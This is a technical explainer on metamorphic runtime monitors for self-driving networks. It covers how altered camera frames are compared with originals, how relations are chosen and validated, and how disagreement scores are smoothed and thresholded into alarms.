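# Metamorphic relations as runtime monitors for driving AI: comparing predictions on original and altered camera frames

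## Why driving networks need a monitor, and what a metamorphic relation is

A metamorphic runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a neural network and continually estimates whether the network's output is reliable. In a car, it copies each camera image, changes the copy slightly, runs the driving network on both images and compares the two outputs. The designers choose changes whose effect on the correct output they already know. For example, slightly darkening a picture of a road should leave the steering unchanged, while flipping it left to right should reverse the steering. When the two outputs don't match as expected, the monitor treats the network as unreliable and, if the mismatch is large enough, raises an alarm. The approach comes from metamorphic testing, a technique introduced in 1998 for testing programs when there is no known correct output to check against.

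### Networks that label and networks that steer

Most driving software passes data through a chain of modules. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe four: sensing gathers data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), perception turns the data into a description of the surroundings, planning picks a path, and control sends the steering and braking commands. Neural networks do most of the detection in the perception module. They find lane lines, recognise traffic lights, and give each car or pedestrian a label and a position. Some systems instead use an end-to-end design, in which one network replaces perception, planning and control.

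Researchers have reused DAVE-2, an end-to-end driving network built at the chip maker NVIDIA, in later experiments with monitors. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the network takes a frame from one front-facing camera and returns a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Driving straight ahead would make r infinite, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero, with left turns negative and right turns positive. The team recorded about 72 hours of human driving and adjusted the network's weights until its output was close to the human's value for the same frame. They did not explicitly train it to recognise lane lines. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads.

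A driving network returns a steering command for every frame, whatever the frame contains. When Bojarski and colleagues gave theirs a picture of a forest with no road, the activity in its first two layers was mostly noise. The network still outputs a command for such a picture, and that command looks no different from one for a normal road image.

### The missing right answer

In software testing, a test oracle is a means of telling a right output from a wrong one. Often the oracle is just a comparison with an expected output, but Segura, Fraser and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* that this is not always practical. The lack of a usable oracle is called the oracle problem.

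During training, a steering network's output can be compared with the angle a human driver chose for each frame, which serves as an approximate oracle. On the road, the network steers in place of the human, so there is no second angle to compare with. If a device could supply the correct angle in time, the car would use that device to steer. A car drifting out of its lane shows that it was steering badly a moment earlier, but by then the information is of little use.

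Engineers also cannot write a rule in advance that gives the right answer. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) observe in *DeepTest* that a full specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver, and that a given image usually has no single correct steering angle. Perception networks have a similar problem. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) note in *Connected Dependability Cage* that "detect pedestrians" is easy to state as a goal, but nobody knows how to translate it into requirements on pixels that cover every posture and lighting condition. The established safety standards for road vehicles assume that such complete requirements exist.

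### Metamorphic relations

You can check a program that computes sines without knowing the correct values, because sin(−x) = −sin(x). If the program returns 0.6442 for 0.7 and −0.6431 for −0.7, it contains a fault, though the comparison alone does not reveal which of the two values is wrong. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this identity as an example, along with sin(x + 2π) = sin(x).

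Such a rule is a metamorphic relation: it states how a system's output should change, or stay the same, when someone changes its input in a given way. Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Applications without Test Oracles*, express it with two functions, t and g, and require that every input x to a program f satisfy the equation

f(t(x)) = g(f(x)).

Here t changes the input and g gives the matching change of the output. In the first sine identity, both t and g reverse the sign. In the second, t adds 2π and g leaves the output unchanged. The two parts of a metamorphic relation are called the input relation and the output relation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes a metamorphic relation as the implication that if the input relation holds, the output relation must hold too. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment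 of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give a more general definition, in which a relation may join two or more inputs. They describe it as a necessary property of a correct system. It is not sufficient for correctness, because a program that returns zero for every input also satisfies both sine identities.

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of brightening an image. The input relation is that the second image is a slightly brightened copy of the first, and the output relation is that the two outputs are approximately equal. In a car, the source frame is the image the camera captured, and the altered frame is the changed copy. An invariance relation is one where the output should stay the same, as with brightening. Under the mirror relation, flipping the image left to right should reverse the sign of the steering angle.

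The sine identity is a theorem, whereas the claim that a brighter picture calls for approximately the same steering is an engineer's judgement, sound for small changes and doubtful for large ones. Where the judgement is poor, a violation is much weaker evidence of a fault. Terragni's group applied metamorphic relations to language models, checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real failures, partly because a paraphrase or a misspelling can change the meaning of a sentence.

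### From test bench to running software

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers study the test cases that expose an error but usually do nothing more with the ones that pass, even though these can still be useful. One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, with a bug that makes it skip one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. A search for 25 correctly returns position 6. That result gives the expected answers for two more tests, because the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40, must be at positions 5 and 7. Searches for those two numbers fail, which exposes the bug.

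Chen and colleagues meant the method for software in production as well as in development, because nobody normally verifies the many outputs of a released program. They set two conditions. First, constructing the new case and checking its result must take less time than running the program, a limit they took from Blum's work on program checkers, which are small programs that verify the output of larger ones. Second, a check in production must not modify the production database. Both conditions apply almost unchanged in a car, where altering the image must be fast and the steering output for the altered frame must never reach the wheels.

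Driving networks first met the technique in offline tests. Tian and colleagues took three networks that had placed well in a public steering contest run by the online school Udacity, and altered recorded road images by changing brightness or contrast, blurring, rotating, adding fog or rain, and so on. They considered the plain rule that the angle must stay identical and gave it up, since a tight rule produces many false positives and a loose one many false negatives. Their final rule was

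(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ is the human driver's angle, θₜ the network's angle for the altered image, MSE the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ a tolerance that the tester sets. With λ at 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours, of which the researchers, looking through them by eye, judged 130 to be safe after all. The total deserves some caution. One network in artificial fog accounts for 4,112 of the cases, and the fog count for all three networks runs from 9,018 at λ = 1 down to 2,801 at λ = 10. For a monitor, though, the main obstacle is θ̂. The rule needs the human's angle, so it works on recordings and cannot work on the road.

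Zhang and colleagues dropped the human label. They also objected that DeepTest's fog and rain looked unrealistic, which made it unclear whether the network or the image caused a failure. They instead used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on frames from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to add those conditions to sunny highway footage. A frame counted as inconsistent if the steering angles for the original and altered versions differed by more than a set bound. The counts for three Udacity networks follow.

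| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

The size of a disagreement evidently provides information that a pass/fail result omits. In rain, Chauffeur and Rwightman have similar counts at 10°, but hardly any of their disagreements are large. Autumn's count is the same at both bounds. Since the angles in the Udacity data lie within 25° of straight ahead, a gap of 40° is most of the available range, and Autumn's 5,279 disagreements look more like a single general failure on synthetic rain than separate mistakes.

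Checking software while it runs predates both of these tests. A 2009 Columbia University report was titled *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs*. *Using Runtime Testing to Detect Defects in Applications without Test Oracles*, by Murphy and Kaiser, proposed testing released programs in the field, using the metamorphic relations of their functions as built-in oracles. Murphy and colleagues later built a tool, Columbus, that intercepts each call to a function f with input x and opens a sandbox, an isolated copy of the program's current state. Columbus computes f(t(x)) in the sandbox, compares it with g(f(x)), and logs the result. It returns only f(x) to the program, which continues normally.

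To test Columbus, the team planted 1,772 faults, one at a time, in nine programs for tasks such as classification, text search and intrusion detection. Columbus exposed 90.4% of them. Ordinary assertions, which are conditions on a function's values such as "this frequency is never negative", exposed 84.5%, and the two methods together exposed 95%. A check took about 0.4 milliseconds on average in C programs and 3.5 in Java programs. The experiment could not show how often Columbus raises false alarms, because the team derived the relations from fault-free runs on the same inputs, so any violation had to come from a planted fault.

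A journal article with the same title, *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Applications Without Test Oracles*, reports that checking individual functions exposes 170% more faults on average than checking only the whole program. Murphy and colleagues' counts give the same average, but it comes largely from the intrusion detector, where the number of exposed faults rose from 2 to 29. For all nine programs combined, the number rose from 1,465 to 1,602, or about 9%.

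### What changes on the road

A neural network rarely returns exactly the same number for a frame and its altered copy, so a strict pass-or-fail check would fail almost constantly. MarMot, a monitor by Ayerdi and colleagues that applies the idea to steering, therefore computes a graded disagreement score, which is the distance between the output expected for the altered frame and the network's actual output. If the network steers 5° to the right on the source frame, the mirror relation implies that it should steer 5° to the left on the flipped copy. If it steers 4° to the left instead, the score is 1°. A high score means low confidence, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

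The monitor also has little time. DAVE-2 processes 30 frames a second, so the monitor's extra run of the network has to fit within the roughly 33 milliseconds available for each frame.

An alarm protects people only if the car responds to it. Ayerdi and colleagues list handing control to a human driver, slowing down, and stopping as possible responses. The available options depend on the car's level of automation. In the standard scale that Tang and colleagues summarise, a Level 2 system steers and brakes under a driver who remains responsible, and a Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, must handle its own failures within the conditions it was designed for, and it cannot hand over control if nobody is at the wheel.

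Aslam and colleagues propose a longer list of responses. One of their monitors compares separate perception networks, and the other looks for unfamiliar scenes. Neither is metamorphic, but the responses would suit any monitor. The car can ignore the network that disagrees with the rest, switch to a simpler rule-based system that uses lidar, carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as a controlled stop, brake at once, or call a remote operator. In a car-park trial with a Volkswagen ID.3, the team put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera network labelled it a truck, the lidar network assigned it no vehicle class, and the mismatch triggered an emergency stop. The trial was qualitative, and the team had not yet validated the automatic switch to the rule-based system, so the emergency stop has the most evidence of these responses.

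### Failures, alarms and how to count them

Experiments with such monitors distinguish two kinds of anomaly. An external anomaly is an unexpected condition outside the network, such as fog, glare or a covered lane line. An internal anomaly is a fault in the network itself, such as one caused by training on wrong labels. If a badly trained network drives down a clear road, a monitor that only checks whether the image looks unusual can't detect the fault. A metamorphic monitor might detect it, because it runs the network itself. Either kind of anomaly can lead to a misbehaviour, but doesn't always. A misbehaviour is a failure of the driving system as a whole, which in most of the experiments means leaving the lane.

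The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of misbehaviours for which the monitor raises an alarm beforehand. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe recordings in which it raises an alarm. In a hypothetical example, a monitor runs on ten recorded laps, and each lap is labelled with its highest disagreement score. Five laps ended off the road, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.2. Five were safe, with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.4, the monitor catches three of the five failures and raises an alarm on one safe lap, so its detection rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 raises the detection rate to 80% and the false alarm rate to 60%.

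Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers also use the AUC-ROC, which does not depend on it. The AUC-ROC is the chance that the monitor scores a random failing case above a random safe one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten laps form 25 pairs of one failing and one safe lap. The three highest failing scores are higher than all five safe scores, and the other two, 0.35 and 0.2, are higher than four and two of them. The failing lap therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUC-ROC of 0.84.

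These figures don't depend on how common failures are, and failures are rare on real roads. If one lap in a thousand ends off the road, a monitor with a 60% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate would raise an alarm on about 200 safe laps in every thousand and have a 40% chance of missing the one failure.

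## Choosing the image changes and the expected outputs

A metamorphic monitor will raise false alarms if an image change also alters how the car ought to steer, because a sound network will then break the relation by steering correctly. Ayerdi and colleagues used only five simple changes, all meant for lane keeping, the task of following a marked road, and tried them on two steering networks. One drives a LeoRover, a small four-wheeled robot, around an indoor circuit of coloured tape on a white floor. The other, DAVE-2, drives a car in Udacity's simulator.

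### The five steering relations

A colour image usually stores three numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Four of the relations change these numbers slightly, and the fifth moves the pixels.

| Relation | Operation | Expected steering | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce brightness | Subtract 77 from each pixel value, stopping at 0 | Same | The road stays visible in the darker image |
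| Increase contrast | Set every pixel's colour saturation to 50 out of 255 | Same | The network can manage without vivid colours |
| Add noise | Change each pixel by a random 0–20% | Same | The network tolerates a grainy image |
| Blur | Average the pixels over a 1×5 strip | Same | Lane lines stay sharp enough to follow |
| Horizontal flip | Mirror the image left to right | Same size, opposite sign | The camera sits in the middle and driving is symmetrical |

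Subtracting 77, about 30% of the full scale, can be a mild change to one frame and erase detail from another. In good light, a lane line might have a value of 200 and the road surface 90. They become 123 and 13, so the gap between them is still 110. In deep shadow, the same line might have a value of 70 and the surface 40. Both drop to 0, and the line disappears.

Ayerdi and colleagues' contrast relation is misnamed, because it changes saturation. Contrast is the difference in brightness between pixels, and Tian and colleagues raised it by multiplying every pixel value by a constant between 1.2 and 3. Multiplying by 1.5, for example, turns values of 60 and 100 into 90 and 150, so the gap grows from 40 to 60. Ayerdi and colleagues convert the image to HSV, a format that describes each pixel by its hue (which colour it is), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (how bright it is).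 They then set every saturation to 50 and leave the value channel unchanged. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) also uses HSV, but to change brightness by scaling the value channel.

As described, the operation fades vivid colours. A bright red pixel of (200, 20, 20) becomes a pale pink of (200, 161, 161). A neutral grey pixel of (200, 200, 200) becomes the same pink, because the standard conversion gives grey the same hue number as red. For a robot that follows coloured tape on a white floor, this is a demanding test of how much the network depends on colour and has little to do with contrast. Unless the description is wrong, the results that Ayerdi and colleagues report for increased contrast are results for muted colour.

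The noise relation changes bright pixels more than dark ones. A value of 200 can change by up to 40, while a value of 20 can change by at most 4. Because the amounts are random, the same source frame can give a slightly different score each time.

Ayerdi and colleagues blurred the images with OpenCV, an image-processing library that lists width before height. If their "1×5" follows that order, each pixel becomes the average of a strip one pixel wide and five tall. This vertical averaging blurs horizontal edges but barely changes vertical ones. Lane lines on a straight road run mostly up the image, so the blur would affect them only slightly. It would affect them more on a sharp bend, where the tape marking the lane runs across the image.

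The flip moves a pixel in column *i* of an image *w* pixels wide to column *w* − *i* − 1, and it has no strength to set. It changes nearly every pixel, but the result still looks like a road. The mirror relation can also expose a fault that the four invariance relations miss. A network stuck at 5° to the right gives the same output before and after darkening, so it passes. The mirror relation requires 5° to the left on the flipped image, but the network still outputs 5° to the right, a disagreement of 10°.

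### What makes a change usable

Ayerdi and colleagues require the altered frame to stay within the network's validity domain, the set of inputs that the system should handle in a specific way. Pictures that would never occur on the road fall outside this domain. The network was not designed for them, so its output for such a picture may be inconsistent with its output for the source frame, even when the source output is reliable.

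This requirement matters because the network might steer correctly on the source frame, the only one that affects the car, and go wrong only on the altered copy. Ayerdi and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that the copy is usually similar to the original, so a large disagreement still suggests that the network is uncertain. This argument is reasonable only when the network should be able to handle the copy.

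Engineers often alter training images on purpose, which is called data augmentation, and their choices give some guidance on what a network should handle. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes random changes to contrast, brightness and tone, along with blur, noise and small blacked-out rectangles. *AutoDRIVE* (2022), a technical report, gives a brightness range from 0.25 for dark to 1.75 for bright. Under its formula, the darkest setting turns a mid-grey value of 128 into about 16, whereas the monitor's subtraction of 77 leaves 51. Training over that range includes mid-grey surfaces much darker than the monitor makes them, so the network should handle the monitor's copy.

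Engineers also use flips in training. *AutoDRIVE* and *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) describe flipping each eligible frame with a 50% chance and reversing its steering angle, to even out recordings that contain more turns one way than the other. *Behavioral Cloning Models Reality Check for Autonomous Driving* (2024) tried flips and other augmentation, then removed all of it. The simulated DAVE-2 network's training data was balanced differently, with recordings of the track in both directions (16,542 frames one way and 15,696 the other).

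The designer must also know how the change affects the correct output, which rules out many changes that look harmless. Sliding an image sideways makes the car appear elsewhere in its lane, so the correct steering changes too. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* handles this by adding an offset to the angle. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) describes a more careful version for a simulator, with an extra camera up to 1 metre to the side and turned by up to 5°. The team recalculated the intended path from the new viewpoint. A monitor that shifted its frames would need a matching correction every time. Tian and colleagues had similar trouble with rotation. Once they turned an image by 30°, the correct steering angle depended on what was in the picture, so they counted only small rotations. Detectors of objects and traffic lights need their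 own output relations, because they return boxes and labels instead of an angle.

The change also has to take little computation, which is why Ayerdi and colleagues left out frosting the image. The extra camera in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* is easy to add in a simulator, but a real car would need software to synthesise the view from a position where it has no camera.

### Checking that the altered frames are valid

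In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define a valid input as one that a human expert can recognise as part of the task and label with confidence. Ayerdi and colleagues adopted this definition. A valid image need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look very strange and still be recognisable as an animal.

Riccio and Tonella compared five programs that generate test images for classifiers and had 220 people judge the images. Slight changes did best, and the judges rated at least 96% of the images from DLFuzz, a tool that adds faint noise, as valid. DeepXplore alters pixels more aggressively, and its lighting operation turned some images almost completely white or black.

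Altering an image can change the correct answer even if the image remains valid. Among valid altered photographs of house numbers, only 38% on average kept their original label. The judges read one as a 1, although it came from a different digit. The programs were searching for images that fool a classifier, so these percentages don't carry over to a fixed blur on road frames. But they show that someone has to check that the road is still recognisable and that the correct steering still satisfies the output relation.

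Ayerdi and colleagues looked through the altered images to confirm that the road was still clearly visible. They also confirmed that the networks could drive correctly on altered frames in normal conditions. For the mirror relation, this can work only if the network's steering output is reversed before it reaches the wheels.

The test drive is the more informative check because it involves the network as well as the human eye. However, a car that steers slightly wrong on one frame can correct itself on the next, so it can complete a clean lap despite many small errors, which still raise the disagreement score. Normal conditions are also easier than fog or darkness, where the source frame is already degraded before the monitor degrades it further. Riccio and Tonella describe a similar problem in programs that limit each change but let the changes add up. They suggest limiting the total distance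 between the original and the altered image. In a car that would not be enough, because the original may already be barely readable. Limiting how dark the altered frame may become would address the problem more directly.

### Telling a bad network from a bad test

If a relation doesn't apply to a frame, disagreement on that frame is false evidence against the network. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tackle this problem for networks that predict physical processes such as the flow of fluids. They admit a relation only if it meets four conditions:

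- It has a basis in physics or in how the software works.
- The case at hand meets the preconditions of the change.
- The boundaries of the problem, and the rule for comparing outputs, still make sense after the change.
- The tolerance is larger than the error of the measurement itself.

If the network breaks an admitted relation, the verdict is "fail". If the altered case lies outside the relation's domain, the verdict is "out-of-relation-domain", and the result doesn't count against the network.

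One of the tests by Li and colleagues uses a mirror relation. The network predicts the flow past a cylinder in a channel, and flipping the channel should flip the flow if the channel is symmetrical. In the test data the cylinder sits 7.2 mm off centre. The network failed an approximate version of the test on all ten frames, with a median relative error of 0.74, but an unknown share of that error came from the asymmetrical channel rather than the network. They then built a perfectly symmetrical channel with no cylinder, where the exact relation applies. The network failed there too, with a relative error of 1.10, which shows that it lacks the symmetry. The size of that error is less informative, because an empty channel is unlike the data the network was built for. In a second task, predicting air flow past a wing, they rejected the mirror relation because the air met the wing at an angle.

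Plausible relations often fail this kind of screening. Li and colleagues had three language models propose relations without showing them the conditions. Of 25 candidates, a panel of rater models kept 4, downgraded 2, deferred 6 and rejected 13. The exact split is uncertain because the raters were also language models, but the result suggests that sounding sensible is not enough reason to use a relation.

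MarMot has no separate verdict for an invalid test. A monitor that followed Li and colleagues' approach could skip the darkening relation when the source frame is already dark, and the mirror relation during a lane change. It should then treat the skipped check as missing evidence, because counting it as agreement would make the network look most reliable in the conditions where the monitor can't test it.

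### Where left and right differ

The mirror relation requires a front-facing camera in the middle of the vehicle, which both of Ayerdi and colleagues' vehicles had. If the camera is instead 20 cm to the right of the centreline and the car is centred in its lane, the middle of the lane appears 20 cm to the left of the camera in the original frame and 20 cm to the right in the flipped one. A car with the flipped view would be 40 cm too far left and should steer right, but the mirror relation gives straight ahead as the expected output. A network that steers correctly would therefore violate the relation on every straight road. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* reports this problem in training, where only frames from the centre camera were flipped because flipping frames from the side cameras swapped the left and right viewpoints and led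 to wrong steering corrections.

The relation also fails for overtaking. Ayerdi and colleagues point out that drivers can usually overtake on only one side, so mirroring a correct manoeuvre makes it incorrect. They think the four invariance relations might still apply.

Road scenes are asymmetric even when nobody overtakes. In *Visual Chirality*, a study of how photographs differ from their mirror images, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) note that a symmetrical object can still be distinguishable from its reflection if cameras only ever see it from one side. In a country that drives on the right, nearly every frame of a two-lane road is taken from the right-hand lane, so flipping the frame puts the car in the left-hand lane, facing oncoming traffic. The mirrored steering angle is still correct if the network only follows whichever lane it is in, but a network that also chooses the lane should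 move back to the right.

Writing on signs can also reveal that an image has been flipped. Lin and colleagues trained a network to tell flipped photographs from unflipped ones, where guessing would be right half the time. On Instagram pictures of people, it reached 92%. Some of that accuracy came from faint traces that JPEG compression leaves near the edges of an image, and with randomly cropped pictures the accuracy was 80%. A network trained on pictures without text reached 74%, using cues such as shirt collars. On a second photo collection, the same networks reached only 55–59%. So a network can sometimes detect a flip that people would miss, though how often depends heavily on the pictures. These experiments don't show that a steering network would detect such cues, or that they would change its steering.

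Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) offer what looks like more direct evidence in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*. They trained PilotNet, the network in NVIDIA's DAVE-2 system, on American recordings, once as filmed and once flipped, and tested both versions on Australian highways, where traffic keeps left. Training on flipped images raised the mean squared error from 344 to 930, although it should have helped if driving were symmetrical. Mehraban and colleagues attribute the increase to reversed signs and text, and to the car's changed position relative to the lanes.

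A simpler possible explanation is that the steering angles were not reversed when the images were flipped. The paper describes the flipping but never mentions reversing the angles, and a network trained on flipped images with the old angles would learn to turn the wrong way. Its predictions did tend to run opposite to the true angles, with a slope of −0.47 where a perfect match would give 1. The version trained on unflipped images also had a much larger error than the roughly 4 achieved after further training on Australian roads, so much of the error came from other differences between the two sets of recordings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the mirror relation.

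The rover's track avoids most of these problems because it is only tape on a laboratory floor, with no traffic or signs. However, one of the two test circuits is asymmetric, since all four of its curves turn the same way. On each curve, the mirror relation expects a turn in the opposite direction, which is a fair test only if the network saw enough such turns in training. Public roads have all the other asymmetries as well, so good results on the rover don't show how well the relation would work there.

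### How strong the change should be

Each of the four invariance relations needs a set strength for its image change. At zero strength, the copy is identical to the source frame, so the two outputs agree. At the other extreme, the copy is black or featureless, and even a sound network has no information to steer by. Suppose that subtracting 10 from each pixel makes the two outputs differ by an average of 0.1° in a sound network and 0.2° in a faulty one, subtracting 77 gives 0.5° and 3°, and subtracting 180 gives 9° and 11°. Subtracting 180 produces the highest scores, but subtracting 77 is by far the best at separating the two networks, because the faulty network's average is six times the sound one's.

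The effect of an image change depends heavily on its strength. To create external anomalies for their recordings, Ayerdi and colleagues passed the rover's camera images through 13 kinds of filter, including blur, noise, brightness, contrast and saturation, which are similar to the monitor's changes. The network completed its laps with a mild version of each filter but drove off the track with harsher versions. A monitor's changes need to be milder than the level that causes such failures, but close enough to it to reveal when the network is performing poorly.

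Tian and colleagues screened out changes that were too strong by comparing the network's mean squared error on the altered images with its error on the originals. They kept each type and strength of change only if the two errors differed by no more than a limit, ε. With their tolerance λ at 5, the number of violations from simple changes such as blurring and brightening rose from 95 at ε = 0.01 to 330 at 0.03 and 641 at 0.05.

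Like their steering rule, this screening needs the human driver's angles, but an engineer could run it on recordings beforehand to choose how strong a monitor's image changes should be. Its drawback is that a high average error may mean either that the blur is excessive or that the network handles even slight blur badly. The screening removes the change in both cases, and in the second it discards evidence of a real weakness.

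The best setting also depends on the network, and a strength of image change that suits one may be useless for another. At ε = 0.03, Tian and colleagues counted 97 violations from brightness changes in the network Chauffeur, 32 in Epoch and 15 in Rambo. For blur, the counts were 3, 27 and 11. Chauffeur was the most sensitive to brightness and the least sensitive to blur.

Ayerdi and colleagues list a single setting for each invariance relation and acknowledge that other settings might give different results. A low detection rate for one of these relations could therefore mean that the relation is a poor choice, or that the image change was too weak to disturb a failing network's predictions.

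## Turning steering disagreement into an alarm

### One frame through the monitor

The LeoRover's camera takes about ten frames a second. The driving network reads each source frame and sends its steering output to the motors, as it would without a monitor. MarMot also runs the same network on the altered frame and uses that output only for the comparison. On the rover, these parts are separate programs that exchange messages through the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software, so the monitor can query the network.

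From the two outputs, MarMot computes the disagreement score, u:

u = |expected output − actual output on the altered frame|.

Suppose steering runs from −1 for full left to +1 for full right, and the network outputs +0.20 on the source frame. Under the mirror relation, the expected output for the flipped frame is −0.20. If the network returns −0.17, the score is |−0.20 − (−0.17)| = 0.03. If it returns +0.05, it is steering right on both images, and the score is |−0.20 − 0.05| = 0.25. Under an invariance relation, the expected output stays at +0.20, so an output of +0.17 on a darkened frame also scores 0.03.

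Ayerdi and colleagues write the score as a Euclidean distance, which for a single output is the absolute value of the difference. The same distance could cover a network that also sets the throttle, by adding the two squared differences before taking the square root. The designer would then have to decide how to weigh throttle differences against steering differences. Classifiers and object detectors need other distances.

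The plain distance between the two steering predictions can be larger on bends than on straights even when the network is equally reliable on both. Suppose a reliable network's two predictions always differ by 10% of the steering value. The score is then 0.005 on a nearly straight stretch, where the network steers at 0.05, and 0.08 on a sharp bend, where it steers at 0.80, which is sixteen times as high. A single threshold for the whole lap has to be high enough to avoid false alarms on the sharpest bend, so it allows proportionally larger disagreements on the straights.

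### Smoothing out single frames

One odd frame rarely affects where a car goes, so MarMot doesn't compare each raw score with the threshold. It uses a weighted sum of the last ten. As Ayerdi and colleagues print the formula, the smoothed score s at frame t is

sₜ = uₜ₋₁ + (1/2)uₜ₋₂ + (1/3)uₜ₋₃ + … + (1/10)uₜ₋₁₀.

The formula uses the same letter for raw and smoothed scores, but the terms on its right-hand side must be raw. The ten weights sum to about 2.93, so feeding smoothed scores back into the formula would make the result grow without limit.

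The formula leaves out the current frame, which delays every alarm by one frame. At ten frames a second and its top speed of 0.4 metres per second, the rover travels 4 cm in that time. The formula also gives the previous frame a weight of 1, so a one-frame spike passes through at full size one frame later, even though the filter is meant to suppress such spikes.

The formula may not match the software. Ayerdi and colleagues call their filter equivalent to the one in SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that looks for unfamiliar images by checking how badly a second network reconstructs them. In Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, that filter is a plain average, with a weight of 1/k on each of the last k scores. The two filters respond quite differently when the raw score is 0.03 on every frame except one, where it jumps to 0.25:

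| Smoothed score | Weights 1, 1/2, … 1/10 | Ten equal weights of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 0.088 | 0.030 |
| One frame after | 0.308 | 0.052 |
| Two frames after | 0.198 | 0.052 |
| Ten frames after | 0.110 | 0.052 |
| Eleven frames after | 0.088 | 0.030 |

The printed formula gives the newest score 34% of the total weight and the newest three 63%, compared with 10% and 30% in the plain average. It therefore reacts faster when a real problem begins, but a single bad frame can more than triple the smoothed score. The weights' sum of 2.93 does no harm in itself, because the threshold comes from scores smoothed in the same way. The calculations below use the printed weights.

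### The alarm threshold

Ayerdi and colleagues recorded 37 normal laps on Circuit-1, the rover track with the sharper turns, and set seven of them aside for calibration. They set the alarm threshold at 1.1 times the highest smoothed score in any frame of those seven laps. MarMot raises an alarm whenever the smoothed score goes above this threshold. Each relation has its own threshold, since flipping an image and blurring it produce scores of different sizes.

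If the highest normal score is 0.30, the threshold is 0.33. A steady raw score of 0.10 gives a smoothed score of 0.10 × 2.93 = 0.293, which does not raise an alarm. A steady 0.12 gives 0.351, which does. The monitor raises an alarm when a steady raw score exceeds about 0.113. With equal weights, smoothing would leave a steady raw score unchanged, so the raw score would have to exceed 0.33 to raise an alarm.

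The 10% margin is a judgement. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest 20% where false alarms are especially unwelcome. That would raise the threshold in the example to 0.36, so the steady raw score of 0.12 would no longer trigger an alarm.

A maximum also depends on a single frame. If a reflection on one of the seven laps had pushed the smoothed score to 0.60, the threshold would be 0.66, and the monitor would not raise an alarm for a steady raw score of 0.22. Recording more laps makes such an outlier more likely, so under this rule extra calibration data can only make the monitor less sensitive.

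SelfOracle instead sets its threshold by fitting a curve to the scores. Stocco and Calzana assume that reconstruction errors in normal driving follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, and they place the threshold so that only a chosen share of the distribution lies above it. In their example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 0.038. Allowing 1% false alarms gives a threshold of about 0.065.

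A fitted curve uses all the frames, so one outlier matters less. But it predicts rare high scores from the many ordinary ones, so the prediction is unreliable when the curve fits poorly. Ayerdi and colleagues found that no standard curve described the normal scores for some of the monitors they compared. They chose the maximum score because it works for every monitor.

The 1% in SelfOracle's example is also a share of frames. At ten frames a second, it would mean about six alarms a minute if each frame counted separately. The actual number would differ because the curve describes single-frame errors, while SelfOracle compares a running average with the threshold.

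### What seven laps can promise

The maximum of seven laps does provide a weak guarantee, but it requires the laps to be exchangeable. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) explains this as every ordering of the old cases and the new one being equally likely.

If the seven calibration laps and one new normal lap are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest peak smoothed score. The new lap's peak therefore exceeds the other seven with a probability of at most 1/8, or 12.5%. The 10% margin lowers this probability by an unknown amount that depends on how quickly very high scores become rare.

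With n calibration laps the bound is 1/(n + 1), so keeping the false alarm rate to 1% takes 99 laps. The rover could have recorded that many in roughly an hour, since circuit-1 laps average 363 frames, or about 36 seconds. Even without more recording, using all 37 existing laps for calibration would have lowered the bound to 1/38, or 2.6%, but left none from that circuit for testing.

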